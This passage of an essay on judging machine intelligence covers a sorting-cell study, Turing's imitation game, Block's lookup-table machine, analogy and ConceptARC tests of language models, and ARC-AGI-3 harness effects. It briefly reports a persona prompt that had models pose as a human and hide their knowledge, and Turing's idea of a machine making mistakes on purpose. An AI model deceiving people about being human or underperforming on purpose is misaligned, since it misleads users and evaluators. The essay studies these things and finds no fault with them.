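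As a control, they assigned each cell one of two labels but gave all the cells the same rule. They also repeated the experiment with each number from 1 to 10 occurring ten times, so that cells with the same number could stay clustered in a fully sorted list.

| Rules mixed | Highest aggregation | Highest in control | Highest with repeated numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
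| Bubble and insertion | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Selection and insertion | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.71 |

The control figures are puzzling because, according to the graph's caption, the control stayed at about 0.5. Both could be correct. With 100 randomly labeled cells, aggregation varies by about 0.05 between arrangements, so the highest value in a long run will be well above 0.5 even if the average over many runs stays near 0.5. The size of the effect therefore depends on whether the figures for the mixed lists are also the highest values of single runs. If so, bubble and insertion sort cluster only slightly more than they would by chance.

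Zhang and colleagues suggest that the clusters form because selection cells reach their places in fewer swaps, so they get ahead of the others and gather together until the slower cells catch up. Similarly, if two running clubs start a marathon mixed together, the faster club's members will mostly be near the front by halfway, although nobody has tried to stay with their own club. The results with repeated numbers support this explanation, because clusters lasted to the end only in the two mixtures that included selection sort. The mixture of bubble and insertion sort, which need almost the same number of swaps, reached its highest aggregation 13 per cent of the way through.

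But the paper also describes the cells as acting "as though they have a strong affinity for each other", and suggests that the clustering may aim for a particular value, such as 0.69. The explanation based on speed requires neither an affinity nor a target value.

### The dispute over psychological words

Criticism of the study seems to have been informal so far. The forum post *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?* (vladiim) draws on a podcast episode, *Reaction to Michael Levin Part 3* (Hall, 2026), and argues that the altered versions are no longer the familiar algorithms. Once each number acts independently, the experimenter is studying a system of many interacting agents. Researchers have known for decades that simple local rules can produce complex patterns in such systems, as in John Conway's Game of Life (1970).

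This is a fair objection to the claim that well-known algorithms have hidden abilities. It applies to the clustering, which can occur only in the altered versions, but not to the delayed gratification scores, which the ordinary versions also produced. The post goes too far in saying that agents with different strategies will obviously separate. Bubble and insertion cells hardly separated, and it took an experiment to establish that.

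A broader objection is that psychological words add nothing because every step follows from the rules. Zhang and colleagues agree that every step follows from the rules, writing that "there is no magic here", but they hold that predicting behaviour that nobody wrote into a program may still require other concepts. They add that people who built a system and understand all its parts can be wrong about what it will do.

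If the objection rests only on the fact that the rules are known, it would also rule out describing a chess computer psychologically, even though Dennett's intentional stance can predict the computer's moves with far less work than following its rules. A psychological description can therefore be merited even when the rules are fully known, provided that following them step by step is too laborious and the description gives the right answer. This holds whether or not the rules are deterministic. The sorting lists may not be strictly deterministic, because each cell runs as a separate thread and the order in which the threads act can vary between runs. *Context Completes the Rule*, an informal notebook with its own mixed-rule sort, also notes that the same rule behaves differently in serial and in parallel.

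The paper's best argument is that nobody had found these effects until someone tested for them. But how surprising the effects are depends on what people already knew, and surprise does not show that the system has an ability. Thinking of the lists as problem-solvers helped suggest an experiment with frozen cells, but it could have been useful even if the description was wrong.

### Whether the psychological description predicts more

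The sorting lists do not clearly do better than the thermos by Levin's criterion of prediction and control. A few lines of arithmetic give the numbers of swaps and of errors around immovable cells, often to within 2 per cent. "Delayed gratification" predicts only that some score will rise with more obstacles, and the score did not rise for selection sort.

Zhang and colleagues also mixed cells that sorted upwards with cells that sorted downwards. Bubble cells beat both other kinds, and selection cells beat insertion cells. These results show how a general judgement of ability can mislead, since someone who considered selection cells the most capable because they need the fewest swaps would have expected them to win. The insertion cells' defeat, at least, is unsurprising given their rules, because they wait until everything to their left is in order and their opponents keep disturbing it.

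The psychological description also gives experimenters no new way to control the cells. An experimenter who wants fewer errors around immovable cells can replace the bubble rule with the selection rule, but that changes the cells' mechanism directly. Nothing in the study suggests that a signal or a reward would change what the cells do.

Two further experiments could test the claim about affinity. In the first, every cell would follow the bubble rule, but half of them would act only half as often. If cells of the same speed clustered, a difference in speed would be enough to cause clustering. The second would start with a sorted list containing repeated numbers, in which cells with the same rule had clustered. The experimenter would shuffle the cells within each block of equal numbers. If aggregation were a goal in the paper's sense, the clusters should form again. Under the published rules,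 no cell would move, because the list is already in order and cells don't swap with equal numbers.

Researchers would need a harder case to show that a psychological description adds something. Zhang and colleagues propose two extensions, arranging cells in two dimensions and letting frozen cells recover after repeated nudges. One team could use the earlier results to write a short description of what such cells will tolerate, such as "they accept a small loss of order when a larger gain is two swaps away". Another team would have only the rules. Both teams would have the same amount of computing time, too little to run the full simulation, and would predict the final arrangements in advance. If the first team's predictions were clearly more accurate, that would show that the description helps with prediction, even though every step still followed from the rules.

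No later study appears to have done this. The Levin Lab's preprint list includes 2026 work on other unusual systems, such as training ecosystems, but no second paper with sorting in its title. Pezzulo and Levin (2026) use a similarly modest idea of a goal in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*. A sorted list is a goal in this sense because the cells return to it after being shuffled, provided none is frozen. There is no comparable evidence that clustering is a goal.

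## The Turing test and Block's lookup-table machine

Zhang and colleagues knew every rule their sorting cells followed. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which the judge knows nothing about how the machine works and sees only its typed answers. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) starts from the question "Can machines think?" Turing thought defining "machine" and "think" by their ordinary use would turn the question into an opinion poll, so he replaced it with a procedure.

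### The imitation game

In the first version of the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. Typing hides voices and appearance, and the questions can be about almost anything, from sonnets to chess.

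Turing didn't specify who should judge, what the witnesses should be told or how many games to play. It isn't clear whether the machine should pass for a woman or for any human being. He predicted that by about 2000, an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questions. People often mistake these figures for rules of the test.

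Turing considered the objection that the game is too hard for a machine. A man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by his slow arithmetic, and a machine might likewise think without being able to pass for a man. Turing called this objection very strong, and answered only that it need not trouble anyone if some machine does play well. He therefore meant success in the game to count in a machine's favour, while failure would show little. Another objection was that perfect arithmetic would expose the machine. Turing replied that the machine would make mistakes on purpose, so playing well may require it to hide an ability.

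The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing answered by describing an oral examination, in which follow-up questions show whether a student understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion". His imaginary examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the sonnet's first line, and the witness replies that it wouldn't scan. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine that consistently gave such answers "an easy contrivance", a phrase Turing took to cover devices such as a recording of a sonnet with a switch to play it.

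### Jones and Bergen's experiment

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the game with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people recruited through the paid-research website Prolific. Each interrogator exchanged messages with a human and an AI system at the same time on a split screen, and after five minutes chose the one who seemed human. The analysis covers 1,023 games.

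Three of the systems, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1, were large language models, which generate text from patterns learned from huge amounts of writing. The fourth was ELIZA, a 1960s program that picks out keywords and answers with stock phrases. A basic prompt told the language models to convince the interrogator that they were human, and gave them the rules and some recent news. A longer persona prompt also told the model to act as an introverted 19-year-old who likes internet culture. It instructed the model to keep most messages under five words, use some slang, leave off full stops and not pretend to know much.

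| System and prompt | Judged human, all games | Undergraduates | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1, persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1, basic | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5, basic | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, basic | 21% | 17% | 25% |

ELIZA was a control. Interrogators who were guessing would have chosen it as the human about half the time, so its low score shows that they could detect a weak machine.

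GPT-4.5 with the persona meets any reasonable standard, because interrogators chose it more often than the real person. The other verdicts depend on the pass mark. Jones and Bergen pass a system if its rate is not significantly below 50 per cent, which is easier to achieve in a small experiment. GPT-4.5 with the basic prompt won 42 per cent of 76 Prolific games, which was not significantly below half, but the same rate over 300 games would have been significantly below half. Turing's forecast, read as a pass mark, requires only 30 per cent. Both models reached that overall with the basic prompt, and ELIZA missed it by three percentage points on Prolific. Under Turing's original question, the pass mark would be the rate at which men fool interrogators in the game with a woman, which this experiment did not measure.

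In an earlier experiment, reported in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), interrogators judged GPT-4 with its best prompt to be human in 49.7 per cent of games. They judged real people to be human 66 per cent of the time. GPT-4 would have come close to passing if the mark were 50 per cent, but it fell short of the rate for real people.

### What the prompt changed

The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's success rate and raised Llama's by 18 points. Both conditions used the same models, with the same knowledge and reasoning ability, and the persona prompt included instructions to show less of that knowledge. A difference in general intelligence therefore cannot explain the difference in scores.

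Jones and Bergen ask whether the credit belongs to the model or to the people who wrote the prompt, and call this "a distinction without a difference", partly because developers could train a model to behave the same way without the prompt. The distinction doesn't matter for online impersonation, since anyone can add a prompt, but it matters for a claim about cognition because it determines whether the system being tested includes the people who wrote the prompt. The experimenters had tried five prompts on seven models and picked this persona because it did best, so it was they who found out which manner convinces people. To test whether a model can find a convincing manner itself, an experimenter could give it transcripts of earlier games and let it write its own persona.

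The interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They most often explained their verdicts by the style of the messages. Some judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, although it can solve problems that ELIZA cannot represent. A test of intelligence should separate the two systems, so this result is good evidence that the game, as people play it, measures something other than intelligence. Jones and Bergen conclude that it measures how humanlike a system seems.

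They doubt that superficial tricks of style can explain the successes, because the machine has to seem more human than a real person in every game it wins. But a person who writes in careful sentences could lose to software that leaves out full stops. A simple control would be to convert everyone's messages to lowercase and remove the punctuation before the interrogator sees them. If the persona's advantage disappeared, typing style would have been the cause of that advantage.

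### Block's argument

Better interrogators might solve these problems, but Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) offers an argument that would hold even if nobody could fool the judge. Block first revises the test. People are easily fooled, as when the secretary of ELIZA's inventor asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private. Block therefore drops the judge and supposes that someone could define a "sensible" reply without relying on anyone's opinion. He also replaces passing the test with the capacity to pass it, so that paralysed people and people who play dumb still count as intelligent. Under the revised definition, intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might say.

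He then imagines programmers who list every conversation that people could type in an hour and in which one side's replies are all sensible. They might, for example, write the replies his Aunt Bertha would give. The machine works as follows:

1. The interrogator types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its next sentence, B.
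3. The interrogator types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and prints its fourth sentence, and so on.

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- If intelligence were the capacity to reply sensibly to anything, everything with that capacity would be intelligent.
- The machine has that capacity, for conversations of up to an hour.
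- The machine is not intelligent.
- Therefore intelligence is not that capacity, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

Block's argument depends mostly on the premise that the machine is not intelligent. He writes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for exactly that point in the conversation. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but they are no evidence that he plays well. Block accepts that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence even though people built it, just as a child does after years of teaching by its parents.

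In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar thinks such a machine would have beliefs and intelligence. His version is a human body whose brain has been replaced by a computer that looks up every response in a huge set of spreadsheets. He argues that cognitive abilities are whatever directly causes intelligent behaviour, and that evolution shaped brains mainly for the way their outputs depend on their inputs. On this view, a table with the same inputs and outputs would have the same abilities. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson object that a table is static, because someone wrote everything in it beforehand and only the active entry changes. Pelczar replies that the active entry depends on everything that has happened so far, so the machine's later responses depend on its past.

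He is right about that, but there is still an important difference in how a person and the table produce their replies. When someone tells a friend that a party has moved from Friday to Saturday, one change in her memory alters what she says about when she will buy a present, whether she can babysit on Friday and how she will get home. The table's programmers had to write each of those replies separately, for every conversation in which the news might come up, and nothing in the machine connects them. Pelczar allows that cognition might depend on how a brain produces behaviour, but thinks nobody has given a good reason to believe it does. The ability to use one piece of information for many purposes seems a good reason.

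### How large the table would be

Suppose the interrogator can type any of a million sentences at each turn, and each stored reply takes up 100 bytes, or about 100 characters.

| Turns | Replies to store | Space needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁶ | 100 megabytes |
| 2 | 10¹² | 100 terabytes |
| 3 | 10¹⁸ | 100 million terabytes |
| 10 | 10⁶⁰ | 10⁶² bytes |

A phone could store the lookup table for a one-turn conversation. The Earth has a mass of about 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms and its atoms average about 4 × 10⁻²⁶ kilograms each, so it contains roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms. To hold the table for a ten-turn conversation, each of those atoms would have to store ten billion replies.

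Block considers an hour-long conversation of 100 sentences, each chosen from 10¹⁵ meaningful ones, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. He points out that a branching tree with only one reply to each of the interrogator's remarks would save a lot of space. But the interrogator's 50 sentences would still produce 10⁷⁵⁰ branches.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber argues in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) that physics rules the machine out. A bigger store holds more replies, but signals take longer to cross it. In Shieber's accompanying calculations, *Calculating the critical Turing Test length* (2014), the longest test such a machine could pass depends on factors including the radius of its store and how densely it can hold information. His blog post *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) puts this limit at a few seconds.

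Block had already answered that his machine only has to be logically possible. If someone defines a square as a figure with four equal sides, a rhombus without right angles refutes the definition even if nobody has ever drawn one. This is a good answer to anyone who defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly. It doesn't help a sceptic explain the behaviour of an actual machine, because no actual machine can work this way. But anyone who rules out the table on physical grounds is using a fact about the inside of the machine, its storage capacity, to interpret what it types.

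Block also suggests a smaller machine with a few trees of stored replies and tricks like ELIZA's, since real people get bored, misread questions and ramble. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) argues that the table must be exhaustive and not depend on vaguely imagined tricks. That seems right, because tricks that could handle anything an interrogator might ask would have to be very good, and nobody can call them unintelligent without knowing what they are. The article also rules out tables made by sentient beings who act out a response to every possible input, since real thought would have gone into those replies beforehand.

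### The test as evidence

Many people would reply that passing the test is evidence of intelligence rather than a definition of it. Turing's position is unclear. He called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion", which suggests that he wanted the game to replace it, but he also compared the game to an oral examination, where good answers are a sign of something else. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, tries to reconcile the philosophers' view that passing cannot be enough for intelligence with the strong feeling that a machine's passing would matter.

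If the test is treated as evidence of intelligence, Block's machine is one rival explanation of a pass, with a probability close to zero. The strength of that evidence then depends on how far a pass helps to rule out unintelligent systems that people can build. This reply to Block means giving up the claim that behaviour settles whether a system is intelligent, and it is consistent with Feest's view that operational definitions are provisional. It also makes other rival explanations more important than the lookup table, such as a well-chosen persona or an interrogator who judges by spelling. Jones and Bergen's finding that GPT-4o scored no better than ELIZA is a more serious problem for the test as evidence than Block's argument.

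### Limits on length, storage and learning

An interrogator could exclude the table using behaviour alone by choosing the test's length at random, because the programmers have to know how long the test will last. A table built for ten turns has nothing to print on the eleventh. Block replies that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a test that lasted five hundred years. A long enough conversation would expose any given table, but whatever length the test is fixed at, some imaginable table would pass. A random length is therefore a good control when testing a particular machine, though it does not answer Block's objection to the definition.

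A limit on storage works better because it can distinguish a program from a lookup table that gives the same answers. On the Manchester computer, Turing ran a program that used 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-digit number with another number. He defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict the next one. A table that did the same job would need 10¹⁶ entries.

The same reasoning applies to conversation. Turing thought that 10⁹ binary digits of storage would be enough to play his game. If each reply took 100 bytes, or 800 binary digits, a table with a million replies to the interrogator's first sentence would use 800 million of them. A machine with that much storage that kept up a sensible conversation on any subject for ten turns would have to produce its replies in some other way.

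Block considers a similar amendment based on Newell and Simon's view that intelligence must prevent search from growing exponentially. He correctly replies that adopting the amendment concedes his conclusion, because it restricts what goes on inside the machine. He adds that people may not avoid exponential growth entirely, and that if postponing it is enough, some version of his table might qualify. Shieber's limit of a few seconds makes this second point unconvincing for real machines.

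Block also describes a machine that no limit on search would exclude. It computes the movements of all the particles in a person's body and types whatever she would type. The same apparatus could do this for an hour or a year. Block thinks this machine is not intelligent either, but that is much less obvious. News about the party would change one part of the simulated memory and, as a result, many later answers, just as it would for the friend.

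The lookup table also doesn't meet the computer scientist François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, because it acquires none. But to apply such a definition, the tester has to know what the system had stored before the test and how much training it had received, which a transcript of the conversation doesn't show.

### Whether to look inside

*An Objective Laboratory Protocol for Evaluating Cognition of Non-Human Systems* (Jilk, 2021) proposes that examiners give a system questions its designers have already seen, and also study its mechanism and training, because it might simply recognise each question and look up the answer. If the system does well and has a promising design, the examiners might start with 10 to 20 per cent confidence that it matches human cognition. Other people then set questions that the designers have never seen, and on which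 people average 75 to 90 per cent. A good score raises the examiners' confidence moderately, and a very poor one lowers it sharply.

Asking new questions is a good control against any lookup table that someone could actually build. Examining the mechanism is less reliable, because the examiner's starting estimate depends on which designs she finds promising. If she believes that only something like a brain can think, she will start near zero, and the system will need many more successes to persuade her.

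An intervention would depend less on the examiner's opinions. Suppose a tester can find where a system stores the date of the party. She changes Saturday to Sunday, then asks twenty questions whose answers depend on the date and twenty whose answers don't. If the system uses one record for many purposes, the first twenty answers should change to fit and the others should stay the same. If someone stored each answer separately, changing one entry would change only one answer, which would refute the claim that the system works out its answers from what it has been told. Turning the thermostat's dial was a simple test of the same kind.

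The protocol should include such interventions whenever two explanations predict the same conversation. They do not require the system to work like a brain. Block imagines Martians who talk, trade and make films as people do but process information quite differently. He thinks denying their intelligence would be chauvinism, and his argument excludes only one way of producing sensible replies. A tester who has no access to the inside of a Martian, or of a commercial model whose owner keeps its workings secret, can still ask new questions and vary the length of the conversation. She can then say how well the system answers, but she will have weaker grounds for saying how it produces those answers.

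## Language models on analogy and abstraction tests

Testers who cannot see inside a commercial model can still change the test questions in ways that should not matter to anyone who has the ability being tested. Researchers did this in a dispute over whether the language model GPT-3 could reason by analogy. Later tests raised another problem, because a model's score can depend heavily on the software around it.

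### One puzzle in two alphabets

The psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu claimed in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) that GPT-3 could solve new kinds of analogy problem without training on them. Some of the problems were letter-string analogies, puzzles that Douglas Hofstadter devised in the 1980s to study how people find analogies. For example, a b c d changes to a b c e, and the solver has to change i j k l in the same way. Most people answer i j k m, because the last letter moved forward by one. On a set of these puzzles, GPT-3 did better overall than a group of 57 undergraduates.

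GPT-3 was trained on text in which letters often appear in alphabetical order, so it might have been continuing familiar sequences without working out any rule. In *Response* (2023), Damian Hodel and Jevin West tested this by shuffling the alphabet so that k, for example, is followed by w, b, f, z and t. They showed the solver the whole new order and based the puzzles on it.

| | Ordinary alphabet | Shuffled, one letter on | Shuffled, two letters on |
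|---|---|---|---|
| Example | a b c d → a b c e | q a h v → q a h g | q a h v → q a h m |
| Puzzle | i j k l → ? | k w b f → ? | k w b f → ? |
| Answer | i j k m | k w b z | k w b t |

In the shuffled alphabet, g comes straight after v and z comes straight after f, so the puzzle in the middle column has the same rule as the ordinary one. A solver who slipped back into the ordinary alphabet would answer k w b g, so a wrong answer can indicate what mistake the solver made.

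Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested people and three OpenAI models on 28 shuffled alphabets, with 2 to 20 letters out of place, and on alphabets made of symbols. They also included harder puzzles in which the second string differs from the example in up to three further ways, such as running backwards or having an x after every letter.

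| Further differences | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 48.8% | 35.0% | 45.2% |
| One | 35.8% | 33.3% | 17.5% | 27.1% |
| Two | 31.7% | 19.4% | 13.1% | 21.9% |
| Three | 26.0% | 16.0% | 7.8% | 19.5% |

These averages cover both the ordinary and altered alphabets, but the last two rows leave out the symbol alphabets. On the simplest puzzles, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did much worse with the altered ones. On the hardest puzzles, people and models did badly whether or not the alphabet was shuffled, so those results are weak evidence about the effect of shuffling. The second row also makes GPT-3 look closer to people than it should, because people found the symbol alphabets especially hard and GPT-3 did not attempt them there.

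The people in this study did better on the simplest ordinary puzzles than the undergraduates had. So, at least on those puzzles, how GPT-3 compared with "human performance" depended partly on which people took the test.

### The counting objection

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied to Hodel and West and to an early version of Lewis and Mitchell's work. They argued that a shuffled alphabet tests more than analogy, because the solver has to find each letter's position in a list, and language models were known to be bad at counting. When GPT-4 wrote and ran code to look up positions, it solved 70 of 120 shuffled puzzles, about the same rate as people, and it did significantly worse without code. Its score was nearly identical with a new shuffled alphabet, so it had probably not memorized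 Hodel and West's published problems.

However, Webb and colleagues also let the version with code write out its reasoning, while they told the version without code to give only its answer. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the written reasoning. A third version, with written reasoning and no code, would have separated the two effects. The best evidence for the counting explanation is that, on one type of puzzle with steps of two letters, GPT-4 failed nine times out of ten, and its one success came when it used code to measure the step.

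Trouble with counting is a less obvious explanation for failures on puzzles like the one in the middle column, where the solver only needs to find f in the list and read off the next letter. When Lewis and Mitchell asked the models to do this, the models usually succeeded. But a puzzle may need several such steps, and a model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will get five in a row right 59 per cent of the time.

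Lewis and Mitchell have stronger evidence from another kind of puzzle, which Webb and colleagues invented. The solver sees three rows of digits, such as 2 2 2, then 5 5 5, then 6 6 and a blank, and fills in the blank. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank from the end to a random position, people's accuracy rose from 71.5 to 77.1 per cent, while GPT-4's fell from 81.0 to 47.7 per cent. Filling in the blank requires no counting, and GPT-4 correctly located the blank in nine cases out of nine. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected the accuracy of either people or GPT-4.

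A defender of GPT-4 could still blame the format. A language model produces text by continuing it, so a blank at the end suits it better than one in the middle. Asking for the whole completed square would remove this problem. If GPT-4 then did as well as it had on the original puzzles, it would have already found the rule when the blank was in the middle. Otherwise, its high score on the original puzzles would have overstated its ability to find such rules.

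Some of GPT-4's wrong answers also followed a sensible rule. Suppose a d c b e changes to a b c d e, and the same change must be applied to m j k l i. Most people would see the change as sorting and answer i j k l m. Someone who saw it as swapping the second and fourth letters would answer m l k j i, which fits the example equally well but is marked wrong. Such answers made up 46 per cent of GPT-4's errors with code, compared with 39 per cent of people's in Lewis and Mitchell's data. Webb and colleagues reasonably take them as a sign that the model was looking for rules.

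### Newer models

All the models in this dispute are now obsolete, but people still cite their scores. The review *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) relies on results for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 when it discusses letter strings. No one appears to have published a shuffled-alphabet test of a leading 2026 model.

*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports newer results on counting, which is part of the problem. Six models counted letters correctly in 80.3 per cent of 3,000 trials without reasoning first, and in 99.3 per cent when they reasoned at length. The two Claude models made no mistakes either way. Counting letters differs somewhat from finding a position in a shuffled list, but poor counting is now a much less plausible explanation for a leading model's failures than it was for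 GPT-4's.

Smaller models still have trouble even with the ordinary alphabet. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports that after two worked examples, two small open models could usually replace the last of three letters with the next one in the alphabet. Replacing the first letter with the one before it was harder. One model, Gemma, produced the correct first letter only 23.6 per cent of the time, but it always copied the third letter correctly. Its difficulty seems to have been working backwards through the alphabet, not identifying which letter to leave unchanged. This supports Webb and colleagues' point that a model can fail an analogy problem because of one step that has little to do with analogy.

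*ARCANA* (2026) tests whether solvers can apply a relation from real objects or physical events to patterns on a grid. People solved these puzzles reliably, and a range of language models did clearly worse. But the models solved several puzzles they had failed when a new procedure made them reflect on and revise their ideas, so their first scores understated what they could do.

*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compares the reasoning that people and models use on riddles and similar questions. People used literal reasoning more often than inventive reasoning, and models did the opposite. Of people's errors on genuine riddles, 57.6 per cent came from taking the riddle too literally. A test of only genuine riddles would therefore favour the models, and a test of only plain questions that look like riddles would probably favour people.

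The letter-string dispute would be easy to settle for a current model. A tester could give it 100 puzzles under each of eight conditions, covering every combination of ordinary or shuffled alphabet, with or without written reasoning, and with or without code. The tester would also ask for single letters, such as the one after f. If the model got those almost all right but still did much worse on the shuffled puzzles, poor counting could not explain the gap. If it did equally well with both alphabets, Lewis and Mitchell's objection would not apply to it.

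### The right answer by another rule

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), Mitchell's group then tested models on ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. The models received the grids as rows of numbers, with each number standing for a colour, and had to state their rule along with their answer.

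OpenAI's o3 solved 75.6 per cent of the puzzles when it could use Python, slightly more than the 73 per cent that people solved. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 60.4 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 solved 55 per cent. But about 27 per cent of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini, and 19 per cent of Claude's, came with a rule that was wrong or different from the one the designers intended, compared with 7 per cent of people's correct answers.

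In one puzzle, the grid is a row of colours, which the designers had numbered arbitrarily, and the answer is the colour in the middle. A person wrote exactly that rule. Claude's rule was to take the numbers that occur least often, sort them and choose the second smallest. Both rules give 3 for the row 2 3 5, but for 5 2 3 the person's rule gives 2 and Claude's still gives 3. Claude's rule fitted all the examples and happened to give the right answer to the puzzle, but it depended on the arbitrary numbering.

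Melanie Mitchell summarizes the results in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* by saying that when the answer was right, models stated the intended rule about 70 per cent of the time and people about 90 per cent. The figure for people leaves out about 19 per cent of their correct answers, for which the rule could not be classified. With those included, people are known to have stated the intended rule for only about 74 per cent of their correct answers. The gap between people and models is probably real, because many of the vague or missing rules must have come from people who had understood the puzzle, but its size is much less certain than the difference between 70 and 90 per cent implies.

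Another reason for caution is that people saw colours, so they had no numbers to sort. Nobody has tested whether they would use similar shortcuts if they saw numbers. The models were also inconsistent when Beger and colleagues ran 48 of the puzzles three times, with each model's rule falling into the same category all three times in only about 55 per cent of cases. A stated rule may also differ from the process that produced the answer, although the rules matched the answers in over 90 per cent of the cases the researchers checked.

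Webb and colleagues count answers based on unintended rules in GPT-4's favour, while Beger and colleagues count them against the claim that models reason as people do. Both can be right, because their claims differ. If a model uses a rule about sorted numbers, that is evidence that it can find patterns, but also that it did not find the one a person would see. This matters most on new puzzles, where the model's rule and the person's may give different answers.

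The models did far worse when they received the grids as images. With Python, o3 solved 29.2 per cent of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40 per cent. Gemini solved 5.8 per cent and stated the intended rule for 23.5 per cent. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, so they could understand a puzzle and still fail to produce the answer. In this study, judging the models by accuracy attributed too much understanding to them when they received the grids as numbers and too little when they received them as images.

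In a preliminary test of a newer model, GPT-5.2, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with symbols such as ! and ?. The model's accuracy on two sets of similar puzzles fell substantially. They infer that it had learned to rely on the usual number code. That is plausible, but the model may also have read symbols less easily than digits. Shuffling the digits, so that 3 might stand for red instead of green, would test this by giving the model familiar characters in an unfamiliar code. If its accuracy fell just as far, trouble with reading symbols could not explain the drop.

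### Chollet's definition and the ARC-AGI-3 games

ConceptARC is a simpler version of a test by François Chollet. In 2019 he argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce almost any skill with enough built-in knowledge or training. He therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, taking into account what a system knew beforehand, how much experience it had and how far the new tasks differ from earlier ones. For example, if two beginners reach the same standard at chess, one after 50 games and the other after 500, the first learned more efficiently.

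ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026 by Chollet's organization ARC Prize, is designed to measure this kind of efficiency with unfamiliar games. A player sees a two-dimensional board and can take a few actions, but nobody explains what the actions do or how to win. In one game, a maze with guards and patrols, the player has to work out how to move, what happens when she meets a guard, how the patrols move and where to go.

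ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public before the release. For each level of each game, it found the median number of actions among those who completed the level, and it scores a system by comparing the system's number of actions with that median. If the median is 40, finishing in 40 actions scores higher than finishing in 120. ARC Prize says that humans can solve every game, but a typical person may not. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the published games.

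The measure captures only part of Chollet's definition because it counts what a system does inside a game and leaves out what it learned beforehand. A model trained on thousands of similar games might need very few actions, as an experienced player of puzzle games would. ARC Prize reduces this problem by keeping some games unpublished, which prevents a model from memorizing them but not from being trained on the same general kind of game.

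### One model, two scores

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses. A harness is the software that feeds a model its task, manages its memory and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with the other, both on non-public games.

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It keeps the notes the model chooses to save between actions and discards the rest of the model's reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and compresses the history when it gets too long. The table gives the scores for different levels of reasoning effort.

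| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the problem in tests of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It could see its past moves and short notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compressed the history instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the published games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced a sixth as much text.

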